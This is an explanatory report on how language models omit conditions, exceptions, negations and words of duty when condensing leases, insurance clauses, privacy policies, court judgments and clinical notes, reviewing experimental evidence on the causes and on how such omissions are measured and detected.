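# Omission errors when AI condenses documents that carry legal obligations

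## What is an omission error, and when does it change someone's duties?

An omission error occurs when a shortened text leaves out something in the original that the reader needed. Clerks and translators have always made such errors, but the errors matter more now because people use language models for so much of the shortening. According to *Interpretation Gaps in LLM-Assisted Comprehension of Privacy Documents* (Dewri, 2025), a model splits its input into fragments called tokens, turns them into numbers, weighs how relevant each token is to the others, computes a probability for every token that could come next, and picks one. Repeating this a few hundred times produces a fluent summary of a contract.

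Condensing means producing a shorter text meant to stand for a longer text or transcript, called the source. A model condenses when it summarizes a document, puts a tenancy agreement into plain English, or turns a recorded consultation into a doctor's note. Things go missing in much the same way in all three.

A summary can be extractive, made of passages copied from the source, or abstractive, made of newly written sentences. Early systems scored the sentences of a text and copied the highest-scoring ones, as *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) recounts, while language models can write new ones. But the difference is one of degree. *Not too long do read* (2025) compared very short summaries of scientific papers and found that human writers used more new wording than any of the models did.

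Copying sentences from a legal text is safer than rewording them, because a copied sentence cannot misquote, but the resulting summary can still mislead. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) had people check 1,600 extractive summaries of news articles, produced by 16 systems that predate today's chatbots, and 30.3% had at least one misleading feature. The most common, in 15.4% of summaries, was a word such as "he" or "that" without the text that explained what it referred to. One summary of an article about Mount Everest opened with "That's why" but omitted the reason. Legal drafting also has many phrases that depend on other text, such as "this right" and "subject to clause 9".

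### Four things a lease clause can lose

Take an invented clause from a lease:

> The tenant may end the lease on 60 days' written notice unless rent is in arrears, and must not sublet without consent.

Those 22 words contain at least six items, or separately checkable units of the source: the right to end the lease, the length of the notice, the need for writing, the rule about arrears, the ban on subletting, and the role of consent. The notice is a condition, a circumstance that must hold before a duty or right applies. Arrears are an exception, a circumstance that stops a duty or right from applying when it otherwise would. Consent is also an exception, since it lifts the ban. The words "may" and "must not" set the clause's legal force, meaning whether it requires, permits or forbids something.

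| Loss | Condensed clause | What a tenant could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A whole item | The tenant may end the lease on 60 days' written notice unless rent is in arrears. | The lease does not restrict subletting. |
| A condition or exception | The tenant may end the lease on 60 days' written notice, and must not sublet without consent. | A tenant who owes rent can leave on the same terms. |
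| A negation | The tenant may end the lease on 60 days' written notice unless rent is in arrears, and can sublet without consent. | There is no need to ask the landlord. |
| Legal force | A tenant without arrears who wants to leave may give 60 days' written notice, and must not sublet without consent. | Giving notice is a courtesy. |

If a summary drops the subletting ban, nothing in the remaining text shows that it is missing. Dewri found a real case of this kind by asking GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which personal information the engineering association IEEE may share with outsiders under its privacy policy. The answer described the sharing at some length but left out specifics from the policy, such as credit card data and conference registrations. When Dewri told the model to read each paragraph carefully and list the items, it included more of them, but still not all.

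The negation in the table disappears by an easy route: "must not" becomes "cannot" in plain English, and "cannot" loses three letters. The change in legal force is harder to spot. The clause has no "must" in front of the notice, but a tenant who wants to leave must give it all the same, and "may give" turns that requirement into an option. (Dewri also describes drift the other way, with "might" hardening into "must".)

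A summarizer also cannot preserve legal force by keeping a short list of words. In *Agent-Specific Deontic Modality Detection in Legal Language*, Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022) had people mark the expressions that create duties, rights and bans in 7,092 sentences from 23 lease contracts, which yielded 383 different expressions. "Shall" made up 44.6% of the marked expressions, and it was used to impose obligations, grant entitlements and even state that someone had no obligation.

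A hallucination, by contrast, is a statement in a condensed text that the source does not support. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for summaries of medical records. One error can be both an omission and a hallucination, as when dropping "not" produced the false statement "can sublet without consent". The missing subletting ban is only an omission, because everything left in that summary is correct.

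The missing arrears exception is on the border between omission and hallucination. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025), in *Defining hallucination is not straightforward*, holds that any statement that leads readers to believe something untrue should count as a hallucination, even if it is literally true. His example is a basketball report that names one team's top scorer and then adds that another man scored 15 points. The second man did score 15 points, but he played for the opposing team. By that standard, an unqualified "may end the lease on 60 days' written notice" is a hallucination for a tenant who owes rent. *HAD* (2025), which presents models for detecting hallucinations, goes further and classifies "information omission" as a type of hallucination.

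For legal texts, the narrower usage seems more helpful because finding the two errors requires different checks. Someone who compares each sentence of a summary with the lease will find the false permission to sublet, but however careful they are, they won't find the missing ban, because no sentence in the summary mentions it.

### When leaving something out is an error

A condensed text has to leave things out to be useful. Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, defined a summary as a reduction of the source by selecting or generalizing what is important in it. She argued that nobody can settle what is important without knowing who will read the summary, in what situation and for what use, so on this view there is no good general-purpose summary. For the lease, the use matters most. Omitting the arrears exception does little harm to a tenant who skims the summary as a preview with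 the lease open alongside, but it may do a good deal of harm to one who reads the summary instead of the lease.

Measures that ignore a summary's purpose can penalize good summaries for leaving out detail. *Focus On Facts* (2026) describes a text-comparison model that gave a football news summary a similarity of only 0.45 to its article because the article contained more detail, although human experts had rated the summary 5 out of 5 for consistency. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), which covers summaries of conversations, calls it "highly harsh and unrealistic" to treat every missed detail as an error.

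A material omission is an omission error that could change what someone must do, may do, is owed or decides. The test is to put the missing item back and ask whether anyone would have reason to act differently. If the lease also records the year the landlord repainted the hall, leaving that out is ordinary selection. The arrears exception is plainly material to a tenant who owes rent, and arguably to every tenant, since anyone can fall behind.

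The answer also depends on which side of the contract the reader is on. In *What to Read in a Contract*, Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues (2022) showed lawyers sentences from 11 leases, four at a time, and asked which mattered most and least to a given party. For the tenant, the lawyers ranked prohibitions above entitlements in about 61% of comparisons. For the landlord, they ranked entitlements above prohibitions in 56%. These differences are modest, but they support the researchers' argument that a single summary may not serve both parties. The lawyers considered, among other things, how large a liability was and how likely it was to arise.

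Materiality takes judgment, and competent people will differ in borderline cases. In the study's pilot runs, annotators agreed poorly when they rated importance on a scale from 0 to 5, so the researchers switched to comparisons.

### Who owes what, and to whom

A bad summary of a lease does not alter the lease. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Contract Law* (2021) explains, a contract consists of promises that the law will enforce, and the parties' own choices are what change their rights and duties. Liability is generally strict: someone who took all reasonable care and still broke a contractual promise is liable, with few exceptions. So the tenant who owes rent, reads the summary without the arrears exception, gives notice and moves out still has a lease. What the omission changed was the tenant's conduct. (Whether the supplier of the summary must answer for the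 loss is a separate legal question.)

An omission can also harm someone who never saw the summary. Sancheti and colleagues point out that a sentence such as "Tenant shall pay the rent to the Landlord" gives one party an obligation and the other an entitlement. If a tenant's summary leaves out the ban on subletting, the tenant may sublet the flat unaware of the ban, leaving the landlord with an occupant they never agreed to.

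Clinical notes work differently because the source is often a conversation that nobody will hear again, so the condensed text becomes the record. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, sets out what that record should usually contain. The extract in its *Delegation and referral* includes clinical findings, treatments, the patient's relevant concerns, the actions agreed and when to review them. Decisions to take no action belong in the record too. The GMC's *Recording decisions* explains that the record informs the patient's future care and helps doctors justify what they did.

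Suppose a doctor promises to repeat a blood test in two weeks, but the note omits the promise. The patient is still owed the test, but the colleague who takes over has no way of knowing that. Facts can also carry duties. Reiter's *Dont ignore omissions!* (February 2026) gives the example of a patient who mentions feeling hot all the time. Omitting that from the note may lead to a misdiagnosis.

A formal request puts a duty on whoever receives it, often with a deadline. Under UK data protection law, an organization that receives a person's request for their own data must normally respond within one month at the latest, according to *What should we consider when responding to a request?* from the ICO, the country's data protection regulator. Deadlines in English social housing can be much shorter. A landlord who finds out about an emergency hazard has 24 hours to make the home safe or offer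 the tenant somewhere to stay, according to *Awaab's Law guidance for tenants in social housing*.

Suppose a tenant writes four paragraphs about a rent increase and one sentence about bare wires beside the sink, and a model condenses the letter to "Tenant disputes rent increase." The landlord's duty to deal with the wires may already have begun, but the staff who could carry it out have read only the summary. The tenant knows about the wires but can't correct the summary because they never see it.

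### Why a missing item is hard to see

According to Reiter, the usual way to find hallucinations is to split the text into claims and check whether each is true. There is less agreement on how to find omissions, because the checker must first know what the text should contain. Lin and colleagues make the same point about medical summaries, where there is "no fixed set of claims to verify". They judge separately whether a piece of the source belongs in the summary and whether it is there.

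A reviewer can measure omissions by listing the items in the source before checking the condensed text against them. The omission rate is the share of listed items missing from the condensed text. For the lease summary without the arrears exception, the list of six items above gives a rate of one in six. A coarser list, with only "right to end the lease" and "subletting", gives a rate of zero for the same summary. An omission rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the kind of item counted.

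Ordinary readers have no list to check an answer against. Dewri notes that an answer with something missing often looks complete because what it contains is relevant to the question. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026) reports the same worry among researchers who assessed AI answers about academic papers. They feared that only users who had read a paper closely would know that a model had ignored an important section.

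People can fail to notice that they have been given only part of the relevant information. In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave 1,261 Americans an article about a school that was running out of water and asked whether it should merge with another. Some read seven points, balanced between the options. The rest read only four of these, with the arguments for one side removed. The groups with partial information rated what they read as just as adequate as the full-information group did, and they were more confident in their recommendation (71 against 65 on a 100-point scale).

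Of the participants who read the full article, 55% recommended merging, compared with roughly 88% of those who read only the arguments for it and 23% of those who read only the arguments against. Some participants were then given the missing half to read, and their support for merging returned to about the level of those who had read the full article.

Consumer researchers call this insensitivity omission neglect. *The benefits of deciding now and not later* (Hernandez, Costa Filho and colleagues, 2023) describes an older experiment in which people read favorable things about a bicycle's ride and handling but nothing about its durability. People asked about durability a week later judged it more favorably, and more confidently, than people asked at once. According to *Consumer inference and the illusion of knowledge* (Kardes, Posavac and Gaffney, 2026), people who notice a gap often fill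 it with a guess, which raises their confidence. Prompting people to look for what is missing helps, according to the studies that Hernandez and colleagues review. None of these experiments involved a contract or a language model, so they show the general tendency but not how strong it is when someone reads a summary of a lease.

Researchers who study language models have also neglected omissions. In the February 2026 post, Reiter reported a quick search of papers from ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology: 96 mentioned "hallucination" and none mentioned "omission". For EMNLP 2025, another large conference in the field, the counts were 64 and 1. In an early-2024 copy of the ACL Anthology, the field's archive of papers, the ratio was only about five to one, so the imbalance seems to have grown.

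The count is rough because a search for one word misses papers that use "completeness" or "coverage" instead, and two conferences from 2025 don't cover work published in 2026. Some research does address omissions. For example, *Detecting Omissions in LLM-Generated Medical Summaries*, by Oukelmoun, Semmar and colleagues, introduced a dataset and a detection method in 2025. But in November 2026 Lin and colleagues still described research as aimed primarily at hallucinations, even though clinicians who review AI-written summaries now report that omissions are the more frequent failure.

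## Why do language models leave things out when they condense?

Researchers study why a model leaves something out by changing one part of the task, such as the word limit, the order of the source or the role named in the prompt, and checking how the omissions change. They learn more this way than by asking the model for its reasons, which reveals little. These experiments support some of the proposed causes of omission errors. The evidence for others is only correlational, and a few are still conjecture.

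### The length limit

The most obvious cause is lack of room, and there is experimental evidence for it. In *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models*, Trienes and colleagues (2025) had 13 models write summaries of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 words. The sources were abstracts of clinical trials, sections of papers in astrophysics and computational linguistics, and meeting transcripts. For each type of text, they wrote questions that it usually answers. They then split the answers into single claims and measured what share of them each summary supported.

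Even 10-word summaries of the clinical trials kept the focus of the study and the condition being treated. The study design and the statistical significance of the results appeared mainly in summaries of 100 words or more. At 200 words, GPT-4o's summaries still supported only about 81% of the claims on average, and Llama 3.1's about 71%, although the abstracts averaged 290 words. If the same pattern holds for leases, a summary with a tight word limit will say that the tenant can end the lease early but omit the condition "unless rent is in arrears".

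Allowing longer summaries doesn't solve the problem, though. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models on five collections of texts, including European Union legislation. Raters who didn't know who had written each summary found the human ones more informative, even though they were shorter. The gaps were modest, at most about half a point on a five-point scale, and the raters scored informativeness rather than counting omissions. Still, a word limit can't explain why they found the longer summaries less informative.

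The evidence on newer models is mixed. *No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* compared 300-word summaries by GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 with experts' summaries and found no significant differences. But it used only one document, a medical consensus on knee rehabilitation, and failing to find a difference on one document is weak evidence that none exists.

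### A learned sense of importance

When space is short, a model's priorities determine what it leaves out first. In the experiment by Trienes and colleagues, these priorities were very stable. The questions that a model's summaries answered best hardly changed over five runs (an average correlation of 0.98). Priorities were also about as similar between models from different companies as between models from the same company.

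The models agreed much less with people, with an average correlation of 0.24 between what they kept and what experts rated as important. Three physicians all gave the top rating, 5, to the question of which significant statistical results a trial reported, but its place in the models' summaries was equivalent to a 2.5. The experts are an imperfect standard, since those who rated the astrophysics questions barely agreed with each other. But the models' own ratings of importance were also a poor guide to what they kept, with a correlation of only 0.33.

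A common explanation is that models learn what is important from summaries people wrote. Some systems are designed to do this. Lin and colleagues define the importance of a sentence in a medical record as the probability that a clinician would include its content in a summary, and they trained a model on past summaries to predict that probability. The model uses the whole record, but a system like this could still underrate a fact that clinicians usually leave out but that matters a great deal to one patient.

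For general-purpose chatbots, the explanation is conjecture. Training clearly has some effect. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) cites work by Peter and colleagues in which topics gained or lost prominence between stages of a model's later training, but that doesn't show that human summaries caused the changes. Models also don't simply keep whatever is common in a type of text. Only 26% of the trial abstracts covered adverse effects, yet the topic held a steady place in the summaries of those abstracts.

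A second model may repeat the first one's omissions because models share priorities. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested four models on set questions about research on microbes and cancer, and they tended to omit the same information. Gemini 2.5 Pro omitted the most and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash the least. The two larger models made no hallucinations or distortions in 75 answers, so the absence of those errors did not indicate that a model omitted less.

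### An assigned role

A prompt that gives the model a side can change what counts as important. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) used 200 judgments of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, half criminal and half private law. OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 each summarized every judgment four times, with no role, as a judge, and as the lawyer for each side, which made 1,600 summaries. Other models then listed the facts and legal reasoning in each judgment and checked which of them each summary contained.

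Summaries for defense attorneys and for lawyers in private disputes included fewer facts than summaries for a judge or summaries where the prompt named no role. Length was not the reason, since o1's defense summaries in criminal cases averaged 670 words, compared with 337 when the prompt named no role.

Defense summaries included facts favorable to the defense only about 1 to 4 percentage points more often than unfavorable ones, depending on which model did the labeling. Summaries written without an assigned role showed a slightly larger difference of about 5 points. Legal reasoning showed no consistent pattern.

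This is experimental evidence, but the prompts differed in more than the role. Under the judge's prompt, the model had to give the facts first. Under the defense attorney's, it had to give arguments that supported the client, then facts that backed those arguments, then rebuttals, so a model that followed these instructions exactly would leave out many other facts. Three people with Swiss legal training rated summaries of ten cases and saw the same pattern. Their agreement on the facts was moderate (0.61, where 1 is perfect), but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.22 to 0.90. Cho and colleagues also suspect that models may infer a user's role from earlier conversations and choose what to include accordingly, but their experiment did not test this.

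### Position in a long source

Models can also neglect material because of where it appears in a document. *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization* (2024) found that, across six collections of long texts, models summarized beginnings and ends faithfully but neglected the middle. This correlation alone doesn't show that position is the cause, since authors tend to put their main points at the start and the end. The effect can be small. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), the summaries' average similarity to the source ranged from 0.828 to 0.860 for the beginning and from 0.822 to 0.842 for the middle.

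Reordering a source gives better evidence because the content stays the same. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes an experiment in which Olabisi and Agrawal ordered tweets by dialect. The summaries could favor whichever dialect group came first.

A passage's position can cause a model to omit it, but the positions most at risk vary. According to *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026), some models favor the beginning and others the end, and the balance shifts with the task and the length of the input. A good score on a standard test of long documents doesn't rule out the problem. *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) audited 11 such tests and found that some well-known ones, including LongBench and SCROLLS, do not control where the needed information sits. Whether an exception in clause 14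 of a lease is more likely to be omitted than one in clause 1 probably depends on the model, which can be tested by moving the same exception between the two clauses.

### Duties spread over a document

Legal drafters often split a duty between different parts of a document. Suppose the lease that lets a tenant leave early "unless rent is in arrears" has a schedule at the back that defines "rent" to include the service charge. A tenant who has paid the basic rent but owes £90 in service charges is then in arrears and can't leave early. A reader can't tell this from the clause alone, and the line in the schedule looks like boilerplate to anyone who reads it without the clause.

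A summarizer that scores passages one at a time would be likely to drop the definition, making the exception seem narrower than it is. This explanation is conjecture, based on how drafters write contracts and on the evidence on importance. The unexplained "that" in the news summaries Zhang and colleagues studied is a simpler form of the same problem. It would be fairly easy to test the conjecture directly by writing the same exception into the clause in one version of a lease and into a schedule in another, then comparing how often summaries keep it.

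### Splitting a source and merging the summaries

Some sources are too long for a model to process at once. The usual solution is hierarchical merging. Software splits the source into parts and has a model summarize each one, then joins neighboring summaries and has the model summarize those, repeating until one summary remains.

Ou and Lapata (2025), in *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization*, compared ways of merging summaries of a document's parts, using books and documents from 151 US federal court cases. The court documents averaged about 156,000 tokens per case, or roughly 20 parts of 8,000 tokens each. In the standard method, the model that merges the summaries never sees the source. Other versions gave it passages from the source at the merging stage, and with one exception, the best score on each measure came from one of these versions. The version that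 most often scored best gave the model both the earlier summaries and key sentences extracted from the source.

This is experimental evidence that merging from summaries alone makes the final summary worse, at least with the Llama 3.1 models in the study. It is less clear how much of the decline came from omissions, since some of the measures cover only hallucinations.

In a hypothetical lease, one exception could disappear in two stages. The software splits the lease into parts, with clause 4 in part one and Schedule 2 in part two.

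| Stage | Text | What remains of the exception |
|---|---|---|
| Lease, clause 4 | The tenant may end the lease on 60 days' written notice unless rent is in arrears. | All of it, if the reader also has Schedule 2 |
| Lease, Schedule 2 | "Rent" includes the service charge of £90 a month. | The wider meaning of "rent" |
| Summary of part one | The tenant may end the lease on 60 days' written notice if rent is up to date. | The exception, but not the wider meaning |
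| Summary of part two | The tenant pays a service charge of £90 a month. | Nothing that connects the charge with leaving |
| Merged summary | The tenant may end the lease on 60 days' written notice and pays a service charge of £90 a month. | Nothing |

Each of the first summaries is reasonable for the part it covers. The definition disappears in the first stage because nothing in the model's input shows that clause 4 depends on Schedule 2. The exception disappears in the merge. Ou and Lapata's method might supply clause 4 again at that point, which would restore the words about arrears. But the summary would still mislead a tenant with unpaid service charges unless the method also selected the line from Schedule 2.

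### Summarizing a summary

Once the definition has gone from the first summaries, no amount of care in the merge can restore it. *ConCise* (2026), which deals with systems that answer a question over several rounds of searching, gives the mathematical reason. Let Z be a fact in the source, S₁ a summary of the source, and S₂ a summary that a model writes from S₁ alone. The data processing inequality then states that

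I(Z; S₂) ≤ I(Z; S₁)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. The second summary can contain less information about the fact than the first did, but never more. The inequality gives no rate of loss, however, and a good second summary might keep everything the reader needs.

Experiments suggest that the losses add up. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), a model repeatedly translated English news articles into another language and back, and small changes in wording and fact accumulated. Translation doesn't require the model to shorten anything, so this is only indirect evidence about summaries.

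In *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026) ran AI agents through 50 to 200 simulated sessions. After each session, the agent's software updated its stored memory, in some systems by rewriting a summary. The agents' accuracy on questions about past sessions generally declined. To locate the fault, the researchers replaced the agent's search of its memory with a perfect search, and then replaced the memory itself with the relevant parts of the original conversations. If an agent failed with the perfect search but succeeded with the original text, the software had lost the fact when writing the memory.

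Zhu and colleagues attribute such losses to what they call the "write-before-query barrier," which means that the software has to choose what to keep before anyone asks the question that depends on it. An agent can lose a user's instructions this way, and any summary that replaces its source has the same problem. For example, someone who summarizes a lease in January doesn't know whether the tenant will be behind on rent in June.

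### Lost qualifiers in science summaries

A qualifier limits how far a claim applies, much as a condition or exception limits a duty. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, tested whether models keep qualifiers. They collected 4,900 summaries by 10 models of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals, and compared each summary's conclusions with those of the original. They counted a conclusion as broader if it dropped a quantity to make a general statement, changed from past to present tense, or turned a finding into a recommendation.

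One abstract reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide (0.75 or 1.5 mg) controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. It left out the dose, the duration, the comparison with a placebo and the lack of effect on body mass index.

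Asking for accuracy mostly made the summaries worse. Across the abstracts, a prompt telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with a plain request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The table gives results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already had a broad conclusion.

| Model | Summaries with a broad conclusion, plain request | The same, request for accuracy |
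|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower when the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is, was 0 rather than 0.7. For the full articles, the odds were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries that experts had written for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*.

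Experiments have shown the effects of the prompt, but the explanations for them are conjecture. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the people who rate answers during training may prefer confident, widely applicable ones. They also wonder whether mentioning inaccuracy makes it more likely, much as telling people not to think of an elephant makes them think of one. *Generics in science communication* (2026) suggests that developers may have trained models to trust scientific sources, leading the models to overrate scientific claims.

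These percentages don't predict how many lease summaries will lose an exception. The study counted grammatical forms, including any switch to the present tense, even if every other qualifier survived, but lease summaries are normally written in the present tense. The models tested also date from early 2025 or before, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on 2026 models.

The closest evidence on newer models is mixed. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-5 frequently overstated the strength of evidence. When asked whether an operation to fix the shoulder blade helps people with muscular dystrophy, it answered "yes" instead of "no evidence", even though its response included the fact that there were no randomized trials. *CalBrief* (2026), a small pilot with 96 conclusions from scientific papers, found that a system with an explicit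 step for judging the strength of each claim was consistently too cautious. The same models did better with a direct prompt.

### Hedges, negations and words of duty

Models may be especially likely to drop spoken expressions of uncertainty. *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026) compared transcripts of Japanese medical videos before and after a model shortened them. Conversational hedges tended to disappear, while formal expressions of uncertainty stayed as common or became somewhat more common. A patient who says "I think I stopped taking them, maybe in March" is using the kind of hedges that seem most likely to be lost.

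*SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less frequent in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into use. The researchers consider this consistent with AI assistance, but the field's writing habits may have changed for other reasons.

There is less evidence on negation, and the closest finding comes from question answering rather than summarization. In the clinical study, GPT-5 occasionally confused "no", meaning that a treatment has no benefit, with "no evidence", meaning that nobody has shown a benefit. It also relied too heavily on phrases such as "no significant" and so misread some positive results as negative. A model condensing a lease could similarly turn "the landlord has not consented" into "the landlord has refused", and a tenant who reads that may not ask for consent. This evidence does not show whether models make that mistake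 when they condense contracts.

Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) found in *The Deontic Gap* that AI-generated text contains fewer words of duty overall than human writing does. The shortfall is mostly in informal expressions. Averaged across a collection of narratives and a collection of questions and answers, "have to" appeared 1.7 times per 10,000 words in AI text and 5.3 times in human text, while "should" appeared 4.6 times and 6.1 times, respectively. AI text used "must" more often than human text did, at 3.4 times against 2.5. It also used "can't" far less often, but "cannot" slightly more.

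Hart and colleagues compared texts that people and models had written separately, mostly from the same prompts. None of the AI texts was a summary of the human one, so the study can't show that models delete duties when they summarize. If anything, the results suggest that models don't generally avoid "must", the word many contracts depend on. They give more reason to check condensed conversations, where someone may have expressed a duty as "you have to tell me first". A model might replace that with "must", which keeps its legal force, or with "should", which weakens it, and word counts from separately written texts can't show which is more likely.

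## What is lost when contracts and other legal texts are shortened?

No published study seems to measure what share of a contract's duties, deadlines and exceptions a 2026 model drops when it summarizes the whole document. Researchers are still working on how to detect such omissions. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) proposes changing one fact in the source and checking whether the existing summary becomes less probable, as it should if it contains that fact.

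The evidence comes from narrower tasks: rewriting single insurance clauses, judging existing summaries of court decisions, answering questions about a privacy policy, and finding clauses in contracts. It shows fairly well what goes missing but is a poor guide to how often this happens.

### Insurance clauses in plain French

Beauchemin, Albert-Rochette and colleagues (2025) carried out the most direct test in *JUDGEBERT*. They asked GPT-4 Turbo to simplify the French in 297 difficult passages from home and car insurance forms used in Quebec while keeping the meaning the same. Each passage was one to five sentences long. The average sentence shrank from about 19 words to 14. Five law students then compared each rewrite with its original, and the researchers published the results as the FrJUDGE dataset.

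The students were judging legal meaning, which the researchers define as how well a text "conveys the legal details and exceptions and does not misrepresent the law". Ordinary synonyms can fail this test. Under Quebec's road safety code, an automobile moves by mechanical force, but a vehicle can also move by human force, so replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" extends a clause to bicycles.

Students looked for omissions of essential facts, such as the maximum amount the insurer will pay, and for hallucinations, as well as two other types of error. A confusion was a mismatch with the original, for example about how soon to report a claim. A consistency error was the use of different words for the same legal term within one rewrite. (Replacing "automobile" with "vehicle" throughout did not count as a consistency error, though a student could presumably mark it as a confusion.)

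To score a rewrite, a student first put it in one of three bands: accurate (7 to 10), seemingly imprecise (2 to 6) or off-track (1). The student then started at the top of the band and took off a point for each error, down to a minimum of 1. So a rewrite in the top band that dropped the maximum payout would get 9 out of 10, the same as one that used two names for the same car. In the middle band, the same omission would give a score of 5.

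These scores therefore can't be converted into an omission rate, and Beauchemin and colleagues don't report what share of the errors were omissions. Their data do show that it is hard to agree on whether anything important is missing. The students' scores matched only about 26% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.10. They agreed much more, with an alpha of 0.55, on the type of clause, such as a definition or an exclusion.

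Three of the five students gave many perfect scores, while the other two more often gave a 1. The researchers suggest that the students used their legal knowledge to fill in context and case law that the model didn't have, and they see the spread in scores as a sign of how much legal interpretation varies. That seems reasonable, but they then averaged the five scores. If three students gave a rewrite 10 and two gave it 1, its final score would be 6.4, which would make it look mediocre even though none of the students rated it that way.

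One of the published examples suggests how such a split could arise. The original passage, in English translation, removes exclusion 15 from part of the cover "under the following conditions". GPT-4 Turbo changed this to "under certain conditions". A policyholder who reads the original knows to look at the list that follows, while one who reads the rewrite learns only that there are conditions somewhere. The students saw the passages without the rest of the form, so they had to guess whether the list still followed. A student who assumed it did might see no loss, while one who judged the sentence alone might say that every condition had disappeared.

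The model, GPT-4 Turbo, dates from April 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about the models people use now. The task was also easier than summarizing a contract in one way, because the model had to reword each passage but didn't have to choose which passages to keep. But it couldn't see the definitions and schedules elsewhere in the form, which a model summarizing the whole document would have.

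### Summaries of Korean judgments

*TriBench-Ko* (2026) tests whether models notice omissions in summaries of court judgments. An annotator, rather than the models, prepared these, removing legally essential elements from some, and three attorneys reviewed the summaries. Thirteen models then read each judgment with a candidate summary and gave a yes-or-no answer about the summary.

On average, the models judged 33 of the 55 candidate summaries correctly (60%), one more than they would have by always giving the more common answer. Average accuracy was 86% when the researchers had added false material instead of removing true material. Across all of the study's four legal tasks, GPT-5.4, the strongest model in the study, was about 93% accurate on hallucinations and 58% on omissions.

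One candidate summary covered a 2002 Supreme Court of Korea decision about a mortgage. The Court held that the contract was void because the plaintiff lacked the mental capacity to make it. It rejected the lower court's contrary reasoning and explained why appearing in person and signing did not prove that the plaintiff had understood the contract. The summary gave the correct conclusion but left out the lower court's reasoning, the Supreme Court's answer to it, and the point that the plaintiff's filing was still procedurally valid. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, accepted the summary.

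A lawyer with a similar client would learn from the summary that such a contract can be void, but might drop the case on discovering that the client had signed in person, which is the point the Court addressed.

The scores warrant caution. The 55 summaries came from only 11 test items, and some of the weaker models answered yes to almost everything, which lowered the average. GPT-5.4 did not do this, so its low score needs another explanation. The models also had to answer within 64 tokens, which left little room to reason in writing.

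The wording of the question may matter more. The sample prompts ask whether a summary is "accurate", and a summary that contains only true sentences arguably is. Some of the apparent failures may therefore be reasonable answers to an ambiguous question. Either way, someone who asks a model whether a summary of a judgment is accurate shouldn't treat a yes as evidence that the summary is complete.

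### Answers about a privacy policy

The wording of a question also affected GPT-4o's answers to Dewri about the IEEE's privacy policy. Dewri distinguishes omissions, such as leaving out the time limit on keeping data, from "missing specifics", where an answer covers a topic but leaves out particulars. For example, the answer about data sharing did not mention credit card data.

In another test, Dewri asked whether the IEEE would comply with a request to erase personal data under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The answer began with "Yes", gave an email address for the request and warned of a possible fee. It did not mention the exceptions that let an organization keep data it needs to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. When Dewri added "Provide a comprehensive answer" to the question, the model included a paragraph about these exceptions.

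So the model could produce the exceptions but didn't until the prompt changed. This is a problem because the readers who most need to know about an exception are often unaware that it exists, so they have no reason to ask for a more complete answer.

The exceptions in this example come from the GDPR, and the IEEE's policy says only that the organization complies with that law. A reviewer could check the answer against every line of the policy without discovering that the exceptions are missing. Many contracts refer to outside law similarly. A summary of a lease could include everything in the document and still leave a tenant unaware of a right under a statute that the lease only names.

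A source can also fail to address the reader's question. Dewri asked whether users can opt out of data collection. The policy lets them correct their data and unsubscribe from messages, but it doesn't state whether they can opt out. GPT-4o answered "Yes" and claimed that users could do so by unsubscribing. This is a hallucination, but the useful answer would have been that the policy doesn't address the question, and summaries seldom include that kind of statement. A user who unsubscribes on this advice may believe that the collection has stopped.

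These examples all come from one older model and one 2,807-word policy. They show what can happen, but Dewri doesn't use them to estimate how often it does.

### One lease, two complete summaries

Two readers could disagree about whether a summary is complete even if they knew everything it left out. When lawyers ranked sentences from leases for Sancheti and colleagues, they put different provisions at the top for tenants and for landlords. Suppose each party to a lease needs ten items, and six of them are the same. A summary with only the landlord's ten items has an omission rate of zero for the landlord and 40% for the tenant.

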